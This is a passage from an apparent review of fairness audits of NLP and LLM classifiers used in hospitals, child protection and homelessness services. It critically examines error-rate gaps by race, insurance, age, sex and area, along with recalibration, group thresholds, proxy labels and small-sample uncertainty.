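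The insurance gap runs in opposite directions in the two settings, which may be due to the way the researchers measured error. They counted every wrong prediction equally, whether it was a missed death or a false alarm, and this overall rate depends on how common the outcome is. Suppose a classifier misses half of all deaths and wrongly predicts death for 2% of survivors in both insurance groups. If 10% of publicly insured patients and 5% of privately insured patients die, the overall error rates are

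public: 0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 2% = 6.8%

private: 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 2% = 4.4%.

In the real data, publicly insured patients died more often in intensive care, and privately insured patients returned to the psychiatric hospital more often. In each setting, the classifier made more errors on the group that had the outcome more often. These gaps in overall error could exist even if each classifier's false negative and false positive rates were the same for every group.

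Chen and colleagues found the most errors for publicly insured patients in intensive care and privately insured patients in psychiatry. These results do not fit their suggestion that notes predict outcomes better for the group that uses a setting more regularly, because they identify these same groups as the more regular users.

The content of the notes differed by insurance. The researchers used a topic model, which finds sets of words that tend to occur together, and scored how prominent each topic was in each group's notes. In psychiatry, anxiety scored 0.029 for privately insured patients and 0.016 for publicly insured patients, while substance abuse scored 0.016 for privately insured patients and 0.022 for publicly insured patients. Serious mental illness is more common among publicly insured patients, so these scores may reflect real differences in illness. Without an independent measure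 of illness, the audit cannot show whether staff also describe poorer patients differently.

### Missed opioid misuse

Later audits report misses and false alarms separately, and several concern drugs and alcohol. The review *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management* concludes that fairness research has progressed furthest for opioid tools.

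*Bias and fairness assessment of a natural language processing opioid misuse classifier* (2021) covers 1,000 records from the data used to develop a classifier and 53,974 from a later validation. The records came from two health systems. Among patients with opioid misuse, the classifier missed 32% of Black patients and 17% of White patients.

A gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. Afshar, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier*, tested what appears to be the same classifier at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago. They counted 336 stays with opioid misuse among Black patients and 196 among White patients. With samples of about this size, a gap of 15 percentage points has a margin of error of about 7 points.

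The auditors fitted a simple model that approximates the classifier's behaviour on individual records, then averaged the results by race to find which words mattered. "Heroin" and "substance abuse" were among the top terms in every group. The classifier therefore seems to rely on the same evidence for every group, but this does not show how often each group's notes contain that evidence.

The Black patients whom the classifier missed also had higher risk scores for death and readmission than the White patients it missed, and a higher risk score for death than the Black patients it identified. The classifier may have missed them because doctors treating a dangerous infection or heart failure write mostly about that condition and leave out drug use. Comparing how often notes mention drug use among equally ill Black and White patients would test this.

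### What recalibration changes

The auditors of the opioid classifier tried to close the gap by recalibrating its scores. A common method converts each predicted probability p to log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and adjusts them separately for each group:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds.

The developer chooses the intercept a and the slope b so that the new probabilities match how often the condition occurs in that group. If staff keep using one threshold for everyone, raising one group's intercept has the same effect as lowering its threshold. With a = 0.85 and b = 1, for example, a patient whose original score was 30% now scores 50%.

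For the opioid classifier, recalibration eliminated the gap in false negative rates with little change in the other error rates. Lowering the threshold can catch more patients without adding many false positives only if those patients' scores were just below the old threshold, so many of the missed Black patients' notes must have contained some evidence of misuse. If the notes had not mentioned drugs, the classifier could have caught these patients only by flagging many others with similar notes.

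A small increase in the false positive rate can produce many extra alerts. In the Chicago validation data, cutting the miss rate for Black patients from 32% to 17% would find about 50 more of their 336 stays with misuse. Black patients also had 17,232 stays without misuse, so each additional percentage point in the false positive rate would add about 172 false alarms.

Recalibration reduced bias much less in a similar classifier that detects unhealthy alcohol use. On trauma wards, the classifier underestimated risk for Hispanic patients compared with non-Hispanic White patients. On medical and surgical wards, it underestimated risk for Black patients compared with White patients and for adults under 45 compared with older adults. Its developers adjusted the intercept, the slope, and then both, but the measures of bias improved little or not at all.

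Missing information could explain the difference between the two results. If heavy drinkers' notes do not mention alcohol, recalibration cannot separate them from other patients, as with the 60 missed families in the earlier example. The alcohol audit did not establish whether this was the cause.

Recalibrating for everyone at once also involves a trade-off between false alerts and missed cases. The opioid classifier's developers had trained it on a sample in which about a third of patients misused opioids, but the questionnaire identified only 1.1% of patients in Chicago. Before recalibration, the classifier caught 98% of cases there, and 37% of its flags were correct. After recalibration and with a new threshold, it caught 81% of cases, and 72% of its flags were correct.

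### Separate thresholds for each group

A developer can also set thresholds directly to equalise error rates. Chen, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Text Specific and Blackbox Fairness Algorithms in Multimodal Clinical NLP*, tried this on the Boston intensive care data. They used data from the first 48 hours of each stay to predict deaths, and they also identified 25 acute conditions. One model used the notes, another vital signs and similar measurements, and a third both.

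The combined model was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.886 for deaths compared with 0.841 for the notes alone. But in the example the researchers plot, the gap in true positive rates between racial groups was about as wide as before.

Group thresholds generally narrowed the gaps in both true positive and true negative rates, whether the researchers grouped patients by race, sex or insurance. The thresholds also lowered the AUC. To equalise both rates at once, the method sometimes applies a threshold at random, so two patients in the same group with the same score can get different results.

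The researchers also tried changing the vectors that represent words inside the model. They found the directions that separate racial or gendered words and removed those components from every word's vector. This narrowed the gaps less than group thresholds did, but it also improved accuracy in some tasks. For comparisons by insurance, they reused the vectors adjusted for race. This is a rough substitute, because words that reveal poverty, such as "shelter", may not lie along the directions that separate racial words.

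Some groups were too small for reliable conclusions. The test data for predicting deaths included 60 Asian patients and 33 patients who paid for their own care. About 13% of patients in the training data died. At that rate, these groups would contain roughly eight and four deaths. Correctly predicting one more death in the self-paying group would raise its true positive rate by about 25 percentage points.

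*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compares 117 models that read chest X-rays. False positive rates differed significantly by race in all 117, with a median gap of 21 percentage points between the highest and lowest groups. AUC differed significantly by race in only 40. A model can therefore rank patients about equally well within each group but, at a shared threshold, raise far more false alarms in one of them because that group's scores are higher overall. The same could happen with models that read clinical notes, and an audit that compares only AUCs could miss it.

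A hospital that uses a different threshold for each group needs to know each patient's group when the classifier runs. Race is missing from many records, so some patients would have no threshold.

### False alarms in Chicago

Afshar and colleagues audited a newer model, which detects alcohol, opioid and other drug misuse together, on 16,917 hospital stays in Chicago in 2020. They used patients' questionnaire answers as the reference standard and grouped patients by self-reported race. The University of Wisconsin later put a screener based on this model into live use.

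| | Black | White | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | 6,190 | 6,156 | 3,329 |
| Stays with any substance misuse | 445 (7.2%) | 353 (5.7%) | 159 (4.8%) |
| False negative rate (95% interval) | 18% (15–22) | 19% (15–23) | 15% (9–21) |
| False positive rate | 3% (2–3) | 1% (1–2) | 1% (1–2) |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 29% (26–34) | 22% (18–26) | 20% (14–26) |

The last row is the false discovery rate, which is one minus precision. The researchers saw it as the main disparity and described the false positive rates of Black and White patients as similar. Both rates are 3% in the article's summary, but they are 3% and 1% in the detailed results.

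The other figures give more exact rates. Among Black patients, the screener correctly flagged about 365 of the 445 stays with misuse. If 29% of its flags for Black patients were wrong, it raised about 149 false alarms among 5,745 stays without misuse, a false positive rate of 2.6%. For White patients, the same calculation gives about 81 false alarms among 5,803 stays, or 1.4%. Black patients' stays without misuse were therefore almost twice as likely to be flagged, and the difference of 1.2 percentage points has a margin of error of about 0.5 points.

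Misuse was more common among Black patients, which by itself would make flags about them more reliable, so prevalence cannot explain why 29% of those flags were wrong. If the classifier had made errors at the same rates for Black patients as for White patients, only about 18% would have been wrong.

The screener was wrong in 30% of its flags for patients aged 45 or over and 19% of its flags for younger adults, mostly because misuse was less common among the older patients (5.1% compared with 8.1%). The false positive rates were similar, at about 1.9% for older patients and 1.7% for younger ones. If the older patients had had the same error rates as the younger ones, about 28% of their flags would still have been wrong.

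The screener also missed 22% of women with misuse (interval 17% to 27%) and 16% of men with misuse (13% to 19%). The intervals overlap slightly, so the evidence for this possible gap is weaker than for the racial gap in false alarms.

Several things could have caused the extra false alarms for Black patients. Doctors may mention past or suspected drug use more readily in notes about Black patients. The type of drug may also matter, because only 39% of the screener's flags for non-opioid drugs, such as cocaine, were correct, compared with 76% for opioids. The audit combined all substances when comparing groups, so it cannot show whether the extra false alarms involved one drug in particular. Some of the flagged patients may also have misused drugs or alcohol but not admitted it.

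### When patients do not tell the interviewer

The 2021 validation of the opioid classifier tested the last possibility, though not by race. Before recalibration, the classifier disagreed with the questionnaire in 1,091 hospital stays. In 1,081 of them, the classifier flagged opioid misuse and the questionnaire did not. A trained reviewer read the patients' full records and judged that 533 of these apparent false alarms, or 49%, were at least probable misuse. Afshar and colleagues conclude that patients often under-report drug use.

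Of these cases, the reviewer considered 99 definite, 21 highly probable and 413 only probable. A record could count as probable if it mentioned past but not current misuse, or if the patient was in remission. The questionnaire's first question is about the past year, so a patient who stopped using heroin three years ago could truthfully answer no.

The reviewer also used the same notes as the classifier, so a wrong remark about drugs could mislead both. In 345 of the 533 cases, the reviewer relied on earlier evidence of misuse in the notes.

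Drug tests give the reviewer's judgements some support from outside the notes. Among patients with a test result, roughly 47% of the probable cases tested positive for opiates, compared with 14% of those whom the reviewer judged not to misuse opioids. Part of this difference may come from treatment, because the hospital gave opioids to 39% of the probable cases and 21% of the others. The reviewer could also see the test results, which may have influenced the judgements.

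The classifier's precision depends heavily on which of these cases count as correct flags. It is 36% if the questionnaire is always right, 43% if the definite and highly probable cases count, and 68% if the probable ones do too. The estimate that about half of the false alarms are real cases is therefore at the high end of a wide range.

Under-reporting would matter most for a fairness audit if it differed between groups. If half of the false alarms about Black patients in the 2020 audit and a quarter of those about White patients were really cases that the questionnaire had missed, the share of wrong flags would fall to about 14% for Black patients and 17% for White patients, and the disparity would disappear. If half were real cases in both groups, the shares would be about 14% and 11%, and Black patients' false positive rate would still be almost twice as high. To find out which scenario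 is closer to the truth, the hospital would need to review a sample of flags from each group and report the results by race.

The questionnaire can also make a classifier's false negative rate look too low. People who hide drug use from an interviewer may also hide it from their doctor, in which case it appears in neither the questionnaire nor the notes. Suppose 100 patients misuse opioids and 80 admit it. The classifier catches 65 of those 80 and none of the other 20. The measured false negative rate is 19%, but the true rate is 35%. If one group has more to fear from admitting drug use, the audit will underestimate that group's rate by more.

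Staff used the questions to screen patients in only 54% of hospital stays in 2020. The classifier would have flagged another 959 unscreened patients, and nobody knows how many of those flags were correct.

Diagnosis codes are another common source of labels, and they can also be less complete for some groups. In *Electronic Health Record Phenotyping of Pediatric Suicide-Related Emergency Department Visits*, experts read the records of children and teenagers who had come to emergency departments. When the records showed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, Black and Hispanic patients, boys and younger children were less likely than others to have a matching code or stated reason for the visit. An auditor who used those codes as the reference standard would count some correct flags about Black children as false alarms. Using more of the structured data from the visit improved detection and reduced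 the differences between groups.

### Older patients with a history of injecting

*Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs* (Goodman-Meza, Martinello and colleagues, 2026) tested eight LLMs on 859 discharge summaries from the infectious diseases service of a Sydney hospital. One of the researchers read every summary and found current or past injecting drug use in 149. The best model overall, Llama 3.3, identified 82% of these patients and wrongly flagged almost nobody else. Its sensitivity varied much more by age than by sex or Indigenous status.

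| Group | Patients with recorded injecting | Sensitivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 52 | 121 | 88% (82–94) |
| 52 or over | 28 | 54% (33–71) |
| Women | 48 | 85% (75–94) |
| Men | 101 | 80% (73–88) |
| Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander | 35 | 89% (76–98) |
| Non-Indigenous | 114 | 80% (72–87) |

The model missed 13 of the 28 older patients and 14 of the 121 younger ones. The gap of 35 percentage points has a margin of error of about 19 points, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

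The reference standard came from human readings of the summaries, so every missed case contained some mention of injecting. The age gap therefore cannot be due to doctors leaving it out altogether. The researchers attribute many of the misses to subtle or indirect wording. They link 17 of the 27 to past injecting and 10 to current injecting. Older patients may be more likely to have stopped years ago, and a doctor may mention this only briefly.

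The published figures do not show that this explains the age gap, because the researchers did not break down the types of error by age. Only 10 misses involved current injecting, so at least three of the 13 older patients, and possibly all of them, were missed because of past injecting.

Another result suggests that wording may not be the main problem. The researchers separately asked the model whether each patient had injected in the past. It returned "yes" for about 26 of the 28 patients (93%) whom the reviewer had marked as past injectors. Unless most of the 17 misses involved other patients, the model must often have detected past injecting but returned "no" to the broader question about injecting drug use, which covered both past and current use.

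If so, counting a yes to either question might find many of the missed patients. This approach would need testing for false alarms, because only 35% of the patients the model labelled as having injected in the past were labelled correctly. Some of the others were probably current injectors, who would not be errors on the broader question.

The study's comparison by Indigenous status has a different problem. Goodman-Meza and colleagues report a "demographic parity" of 0.58 for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients and 0.88 for others, and interpret this as a lower rate of positive predictions for Indigenous patients. However, the counts show that these figures are the shares of patients the model did not flag. It flagged about 42% of Indigenous patients and 12% of others, close to the 46% and 15% whose summaries recorded injecting. The supposed failure of the 0.80 rule therefore mostly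 reflects a difference in how often summaries recorded injecting.

The records may also be more complete for one group than the other. Of the 710 patients with no recorded injecting, 28 had a prescription for methadone, which doctors mainly use to treat opioid dependence. Some of these 28 had probably injected drugs at some point, but the audit counts the model as correct when it does not flag them.

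### Girls and boys with anxiety

In *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) studied the notes of children at a Cincinnati hospital. They fine-tuned language models to predict which children would receive an anxiety diagnosis, with a separate model for each of five ages from 5 to 15. Among adolescents, the false negative rate was 9% higher and accuracy was 4% lower for girls than for boys.

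Differences in prevalence cannot explain this gap either. The researchers paired each child who had an anxiety diagnosis with a child of the same sex and nearly the same age who did not, so half of the girls and half of the boys were cases. But because the labels are doctors' diagnoses, the audit cannot detect whether doctors overlook anxiety more often in one sex.

The researchers think the likely cause is differences between boys' and girls' notes. Boys' notes were about 500 words longer on average and used different words from girls' notes. Some of this may be because boys and girls with different symptoms went to different clinics, which had their own ways of writing notes.

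Ive and colleagues tried two changes to the text. In the first, they scored each word by how often it appeared in a child's notes and how rare it was in other children's notes, then removed sentences with low average scores. This could help because the models process at most 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per child, and routine sentences can crowd out descriptions of symptoms. In the second, they replaced names with labels such as "person1" and changed "she" and "he" to "they".

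These changes reduced the measured bias by up to 27%. If a 27% reduction applied to a gap of 9 percentage points in the false negative rate, the rate would still be 6 to 7 points higher for girls than for boys.

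## Audits in child protection and homelessness services

Field and colleagues tested three ways an agency might use the 3.1 million contact notes from an unnamed US county. They added the text to a risk score, searched it for people's names, and linked different mentions of the same person, problem or service. For each use, they compared the results for Black and white families.

### Which words go with which families

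Before testing any software, the researchers ranked words by how much more often they appeared in notes about one group than in all other notes. "Belt", "bus", "shelter" and "housing" were among the words most typical of notes about Black families. "Heroin", "methadone", "anxiety" and "therapist" were typical of notes about white families. With so much text, even a small difference in frequency can put a word high on the list, so a high rank shows that a difference is reliable but not how large it is.

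Most of these words probably reflect why the families came to the agency's attention, but they still affect what a classifier can learn. In this county, the data used to train a model to detect drug problems would probably contain relatively more examples from white families, and the data for detecting physical punishment would contain relatively more from Black families.

Notes about Black families used more words for mothers and other women, and notes about white families used more words for fathers and other men. This may be because more of the Black families had a lone mother, or because workers wrote less about Black fathers. Comparing families of the same household type would help separate these explanations, but Field and colleagues did not group families that way.

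### Adding the notes to a risk score

Field and colleagues first built a random forest to predict removal from home, using the county tool's 818 structured features, such as past referrals and the family's contact with courts. They then built a second version that also used 1,000 words from the notes. They chose the words by training a logistic regression on the text and keeping the 500 words that raised the predicted risk most and the 500 that lowered it most. They used only notes from the previous year that contained the child's first name, and deleted or masked names and places.

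The test data contained 14,417 records, one for each child on each referral, and 4,133 of them had notes. Each model flagged the quarter of records with the highest scores. Overall, the text made little difference to accuracy, raising the AUC from 0.758 to 0.763.

The table shows the false positive rate, the percentage of children who stayed at home that the model had flagged. The last row is calculated from the published rates and group sizes.

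| | Black, structured model | Black, text model | White, structured model | White, text model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All children | 20.8% | 20.4% | 19.7% | 20.0% |
| Children with notes | 33.4% | 43.6% | 30.7% | 37.4% |
| Children without notes | 16.5% | 12.5% | 14.6% | 12.0% |

Field and colleagues conclude that the text did not increase overall racial disparities and may have reduced them. Among all children, the gap in false positive rates between Black and white children fell from 1.09 to 0.35 percentage points. But among children with notes, the gap rose from 2.72 to 6.17 points.

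Chance could explain the overall improvement. About 5,000 children in each group stayed at home, so each overall gap has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, and neither gap is clearly different from zero. The 6.17-point gap has a margin of about 3.5 points, so it is probably not due to chance. The published standard errors are much smaller, around 0.1 points, but they cover only the variation between models trained on different samples. Siblings and repeated referrals would make the true margins somewhat wider.

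The gaps moved in opposite directions because the number of flags was fixed. When the text model flagged more children with notes, it had to flag fewer children without them. The published rates imply that the flagged share rose from 37% to 46% among children with notes and fell from 20% to 16% among those without. Among children without notes, false positives fell more for Black children than for white children. Black children were also less likely to have notes (27% compared with 33%), so this fall outweighed the rise among those with notes.

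The county could reasonably use the overall figures to judge how replacing its tool would affect all families. They are a poor guide to the effect of the text itself, because most of the children had no text. The conclusion that disparity did not increase therefore holds for the county as a whole, but it is too reassuring for families the agency already knows.

Among children with notes, adding the text also lowered the false negative rate more for Black children (from 40.6% to 28.2%) than for white children (from 41.5% to 32.7%). The text model correctly flagged about 56 more Black children and 27 more white children, but it also wrongly flagged about 144 more Black children and 106 more white children.

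The gap in false positives seems to have widened because the text model flagged many more children with notes, including half of the Black children in that group. Worse ranking does not seem to be the cause, since the AUC among children with notes rose slightly more for Black children (from 0.683 to 0.707) than for white children (from 0.701 to 0.718). To check this explanation, an auditor could make both models flag the same number of children with notes and compare the gaps again.

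Children with no notes from the previous year were disadvantaged in a different way, because the model missed more of those whom the agency later removed from home. The share it missed rose from about 46% to 52%, and some of these children may have been in danger at home.

### Having a file counts as a risk

The existence of notes raised a child's risk score in the text model. Among children with notes, adding text raised the average score more for those who stayed at home (from 11.2 to 13.2 on the county's scale of 1 to 20) than for those the agency later removed (from 14.5 to 15.8).

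A child without notes has a zero for all 1,000 words, so a decision tree can easily separate children with a file from children without one. This distinction has some predictive value, since the agency later removed about 20% of children with notes and 12% of those without. But a family can have a file because of an earlier report that proved unfounded. Field and colleagues warn that text could encourage repeated investigation of the same families, because an investigation produces notes, the notes raise the family's score at the next referral, and a high score leads to another investigation.

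A developer could measure the effect by replacing each child's notes with the same number of notes that say only "Home visit, no concerns". If the scores stayed high, the model would be responding to the file's existence or length. Deleting negative words from the notes would not solve that problem.

Measured accuracy also depends on when the notes were written. In a separate experiment, replacing older notes with ones written during the current investigation raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.81 for predicting removal, and from 0.77 to 0.86 for predicting whether the agency would accept the family for services. The words with the most weight included "foster" and "placement". Caseworkers use these notes to record and justify their decisions, so part of the improvement probably came from notes that described a decision already made or proposed. A classifier tested on such notes could look accurate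 but be useless to a worker who has not yet decided.

### Relatives whom the software misses

Field and colleagues tested four tools that could help a caseworker find relatives to take in a child. They checked whether the tools found the names of people on the county's client lists, counting only names that appeared in a note. They ignored false positives because a caseworker can easily disregard a wrong name.

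All four tools missed Black clients' names more often. The table shows the results for full names in the notes of open cases.

| Tool | Black clients' names missed | White clients' names missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| spaCy | 27.2% | 22.0% | 1.2 |
| NLTK | 21.4% | 16.8% | 1.3 |
| Flair, trained on OntoNotes | 5.3% | 3.2% | 1.6 |
| Flair, trained on CoNLL | 2.8% | 1.1% | 2.5 |

The best tool had the smallest gap in percentage points, but it was 2.5 times as likely to miss a Black client's name as a white client's. The largest percentage-point gap was for first names, where spaCy missed 38.5% of Black clients' names and 27.2% of white clients' names. The tools tended to miss unusual spellings and names that are also ordinary words, such as "Precious" or "Ruby".

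These rates don't measure how many relatives a caseworker would fail to find, because the researchers counted each name once for every note that contained it. A grandmother who appears in 40 notes counts 40 times. If a tool missed 27% of her mentions at random, it would almost certainly find her somewhere in the file. But a tool that does not recognise "Precious" as a name may miss it every time. An audit aimed at family placement should therefore also count the people the tool never finds.

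The client lists can't fully show how often a missed name would lead to a child being placed with strangers, because the tool would be most useful for finding relatives who are not on the lists. The tools tested are also old, and current LLMs may recognise more names. An agency needs only the case notes and client lists to repeat the test on any tool.

The evidence on linking mentions is much weaker. Field and colleagues had only 200 annotated notes and trained the best system on some of them. It found 84% of the problems in notes about Black families and 82% in notes about white families. For services and other treatments, it found 84% and 86% respectively. This test used just 80 notes, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference in overall performance. If the differences for problems and treatments were real, a summary might emphasise risks for Black families and sources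 of support for white families.

### Removal from home as a label

The error rates for the county's risk score are measured against whether a child was removed from home. Removal is a proxy label, so auditors also have to check whether it means the same thing for Black and white children.

Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, studied more than 200,000 calls to Michigan's child protection hotline. To compare children who faced the same danger at home, they measured danger by whether a child would have a new investigation within six months if left there. Nobody can observe this outcome for a child in foster care. However, Michigan assigns calls and cases to staff almost at random, and some staff remove hardly any children, so the outcomes in those staff members' cases give a good estimate of what would happen if all children stayed at home.

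Calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children in the same danger, a difference of 1.1 percentage points. Almost all of the disparity was among children who would have had a new investigation if left at home. In that group, about 8% of calls about Black children ended in foster care, compared with 4% of calls about white children. Among the other children, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

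Suppose 1,000 Black children and 1,000 white children are endangered, and the agency removes 80 of the Black children and 40 of the white children. A classifier that predicts removal perfectly flags exactly these children. An audit that uses removal as its reference standard finds no errors, although the classifier misses 92% of the endangered Black children and 96% of the endangered white children.

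This could harm either group, depending on whether removal helps children. Baron and colleagues cite earlier research in Michigan in which endangered children of both races did better in foster care, and they suggest that the agency may be failing to protect white children. If removal did more harm than good, Black children would bear more of the harm. A new investigation is an imperfect measure of danger, but the researchers got similar results with other measures.

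The meaning of the label can also change over time. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024) report in *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* that the national disparity declined from 2008 to 2020, mainly because agencies removed fewer endangered Black children. The county's risk model was trained on referrals made between 2010 and 2014. If removals there followed the national trend, the model would carry the larger disparity of those years into later decisions.

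Dinh (2021), in *Understanding the mechanism of racial bias in predictive risk models*, examined another US tool, which uses only structured data to score children at birth for the risk of removal by age three. Among children with the highest score, the agency later removed 25% of the white children and 16% of the Black children, so the tool overestimated Black children's risk relative to white children's.

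Dinh then used deaths from accidents, violence or maltreatment as a stand-in for severe harm and compared them with removal. Among children with the same high chance of removal, Black children had a lower risk of such a death than white children. This fits the Michigan result. If an agency removes Black children at lower levels of danger, removal is weaker evidence of danger for them. The comparison is uncertain because very few children died, and among children with a low chance of removal, Black children had the higher risk.

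In the county that Field and colleagues studied, the calibration error at the highest score was in the opposite direction, because the agency removed a larger share of the Black children with that score. Adding text did not noticeably change this. A county could adjust the scores until they predicted removal equally well for both groups, but equal scores might still correspond to different levels of danger.

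A caseworker's risk rating is not clearly a better label. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compares notes from Washington State with the risk forms that the same caseworkers completed. When the notes described an unsafe home, the form recorded no risk in 31.5% of cases. The rating for a parent's cooperation with the agency was one of the strongest predictors of the overall risk rating. A mother who distrusts the agency, perhaps with good reason, could therefore receive a higher risk rating than another mother who gives her child the same care.

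### How much notes add to a prediction

Some researchers have suggested that the context in case notes could correct crude risk scores. Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, tested this with data on 277 families at an agency in the US Midwest. They predicted whether children would return to their birth parents, using two standard risk questionnaires alone, the notes alone, or both together. A topic model turned each family's notes into scores for 19 topics, such as arranging visits or observing parents with their children.

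The best model based on notes identified 35.7% of the cases in which the children did not return, and the best model based on questionnaires identified 16.7%. This twofold difference may rest on very few families, because the percentages are consistent with 5 of 14 and 1 of 6. With those counts, the 95% intervals run from about 13% to 65% and from almost 0% to 64%. The two models were also tested on different sets of families, because many families lacked questionnaire scores.

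The notes model was correct for 70% of the families in its test. Predicting that every family would reunite would have been correct about 83% of the time. Moon and colleagues conclude that neither source is suitable for predicting these outcomes, and that notes are better used to understand how the system works.

The result may reflect the limits of topic models more than those of the notes. A measure of how much text concerns visits discards most details, including whether the visits went well. Using individual words from the county's investigation notes improved predictions considerably, though partly because the words revealed decisions. The outcome in Moon and colleagues' study was also broad, because "not reunified" included families for whom the agency was still working towards reunification alongside another plan. They do not report error rates by race, and so few families did not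 reunite that a comparison would have been almost meaningless.

### Substances named in investigation summaries

Identifying a drug that a caseworker has already named is much easier than predicting whether a child will be removed from home. In their 2026 validation, Perron and colleagues used an LLM first to select investigation summaries that described a substance-related problem, then to identify the types of substance. For five of the seven types, including alcohol, cannabis and opioids, the LLM's agreement with a human reviewer was nearly perfect (kappa between 0.94 and 1.00).

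This agreement mostly reflects how often the model was right when it named a substance. To look for missed problems, the researchers searched 100 records in which the model had found no substance problem, using keywords such as drug names and street terms, before the human review. A keyword search is likely to find "heroin" but not "father kept nodding off during the visit". The article does not report how many missed problems the search found, and the researchers did not measure how often the model missed each type of substance.

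Their repeat test gives a rough estimate. They ran the model twice on about 15,000 records, of which 7,707 had a substance problem in both runs. The model named stimulants, such as cocaine, in both runs for 1,647 records and in only one run for 484. Since 99% of its stimulant labels were correct in the main check, most of those 484 records probably did mention a stimulant, and one of the runs missed it. If the two runs missed equal numbers independently, each run found about

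1,647 / (1,647 + 242) = 87%

of the stimulant mentions and missed 13%. The same calculation gives a miss rate of about 8% for opioids and 2% for alcohol. Some wordings are probably hard for the model every time, so the true rates may be higher.

A model that misses problems with some substances more often than others can also miss a larger share of the problems in some groups. Suppose 80% of the problems in one group involve alcohol and 20% involve stimulants, and the shares are reversed in another group. If the model missed 2% of alcohol problems and 13% of stimulant problems, it would overlook about 4% of the problems in the first group and 11% in the second, even if it treated identical notes identically.

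Perron and colleagues report no results by race or family type, so their validation cannot show whether such a gap exists. Under its instructions, the model also counts a substance as present when the summary mentions it only in connection with treatment or recovery. A mother who takes methadone and no longer uses heroin can be correctly labeled "opioid". If an agency interpreted that label as current drug use, it would make errors that are not counted in the validation, and those errors would most affect groups with more parents in treatment.

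### Housing for homeless clients

Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, studied 471 homeless people whom a nonprofit's outreach workers met at least monthly from 2019 to 2021. The models had to predict the best housing each client would reach by 2021, on a scale of four levels: the street, another temporary place such as a hospital, a shelter or transitional housing, and permanent supportive housing.

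The researchers converted each client's structured data into a prompt for an LLM. In some versions, they added an LLM-written summary of earlier notes. They tested the models with and without fine-tuning on past outcomes, and compared them with a random forest that used only the structured data.

For each housing level and group, they calculated

|true positive rate in the group − true positive rate among all clients|

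and reported the mean and the largest value. The groups were men and women, and Black, white and other clients.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 61.2% | 0.071 | 0.174 |
| LLM without fine-tuning or summaries | 23.2% | 0.012 | 0.112 |
| Fine-tuned LLM | 70.2% | 0.071 | 0.209 |
| Fine-tuned LLM with summaries | 68.6% | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| Fine-tuned LLM with summaries, told to stress past housing | 68.6% | 0.060 | 0.470 |

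Adding summaries to the fine-tuned model reduced the mean gap from 0.071 to 0.021 and hardly changed its accuracy. Lee and colleagues conclude that an LLM can safely use summaries of notes, and that the summaries can make its predictions fairer.

The test set is too small to support that conclusion. The researchers kept 15% of the clients for testing, which is about 71 people. The data contained roughly four men for every woman, so about 14 of the 71 would be women. If they were spread evenly over the four housing levels, each level would have three or four women, and one different prediction would change the women's true positive rate at that level by 25 percentage points or more. A few clients could account for the entire fall in the mean gap. The difference in accuracy, 70.2% compared with 68.6%, amounts to about one client. The article gives no margins of error.

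The same uncertainty applies to the worst result. When the prompt told the model to focus on the best housing a client had reached before 2019, the largest gap rose from 0.097 to 0.470. Lee and colleagues suggest that this emphasis reinforced past inequality in access to housing. That is plausible, but chance in a group of two or three people is also a plausible explanation.

Their measure can also make a gap look smaller than it is, because it compares each group with all clients, most of whom are men. If a model correctly identified 80% of men and 60% of women at a given level, the rate for all clients would be 76%. The gaps would be 0.04 for men and 0.16 for women, with a mean of 0.10, although the two rates differ by 0.20. A useless model can also have a small mean gap. The LLM without fine-tuning or summaries had the smallest mean gap in the table, but its accuracy was below the 25%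 expected from random guessing among four levels.

The audit found larger differences by gender than by race, and true positive rates were usually lower for women. Lee and colleagues attribute this mainly to the shortage of women in the training data. They warn that the outreach notes were short and heavily redacted, so the results may not apply to long narratives like those in child protection files.

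### Poor and better-off neighbourhoods

There is even less evidence on social class. Landau, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *Designing a Machine Learning‑Based Model Integrating Clinical Orders*, built a classifier to detect suspected child abuse among 33,961 visits to a US children's emergency department. It used clinical notes along with orders for tests, medicines and consultations. Its precision was 0.80 for children from more deprived areas and 0.81 for children from less deprived areas.

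These figures offer limited reassurance because there were only 74 suspected cases. If the classifier flagged about 36 children in each group, each precision would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The abstract also reports an overall precision of 0.83, which is impossible if the two groups include every flagged child, because the overall figure must lie between the two groups' figures. It gives no false negative rates by area. The researchers identified the cases partly by searching the notes, so the audit could not detect abuse that emergency department staff failed to record.

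*The Accuracy Trap* (Moon, Tamura and Guha, 2026) used an LLM to judge whether each of 37,201 notes about 583 families in Toronto recorded progress towards the family's goals. A family's risk score was the share of its notes that recorded no such progress. The score averaged 0.443 for families served by inner-city teams and 0.385 for those served by outer-city teams. The concern is how an agency would use scores that differ between areas.

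Moon and colleagues show that a modest difference in average scores matters more when an agency can help only a few families. In one of their simulations, the scores in two equally large groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and averages of 0.8 and 0.3. If the agency selects half of all families, it selects families from the higher-scoring group about 1.5 times as often. If it selects only 5%, the ratio is about 2.9. An audit of Toronto's scores should therefore compare areas using a cutoff that selects as many families as the agency can support.

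The higher scores in the inner city may be correct, since families there may have more serious problems, but the researchers had no separate measure of progress to check this. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study at the same agency, found that the software could track progress towards set goals but failed where the assessment required a social worker's judgement. If inner-city teams handle more cases that require this judgement, some of the difference in scores could come from the software's mistakes.

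## How often audits are reported and what the law requires

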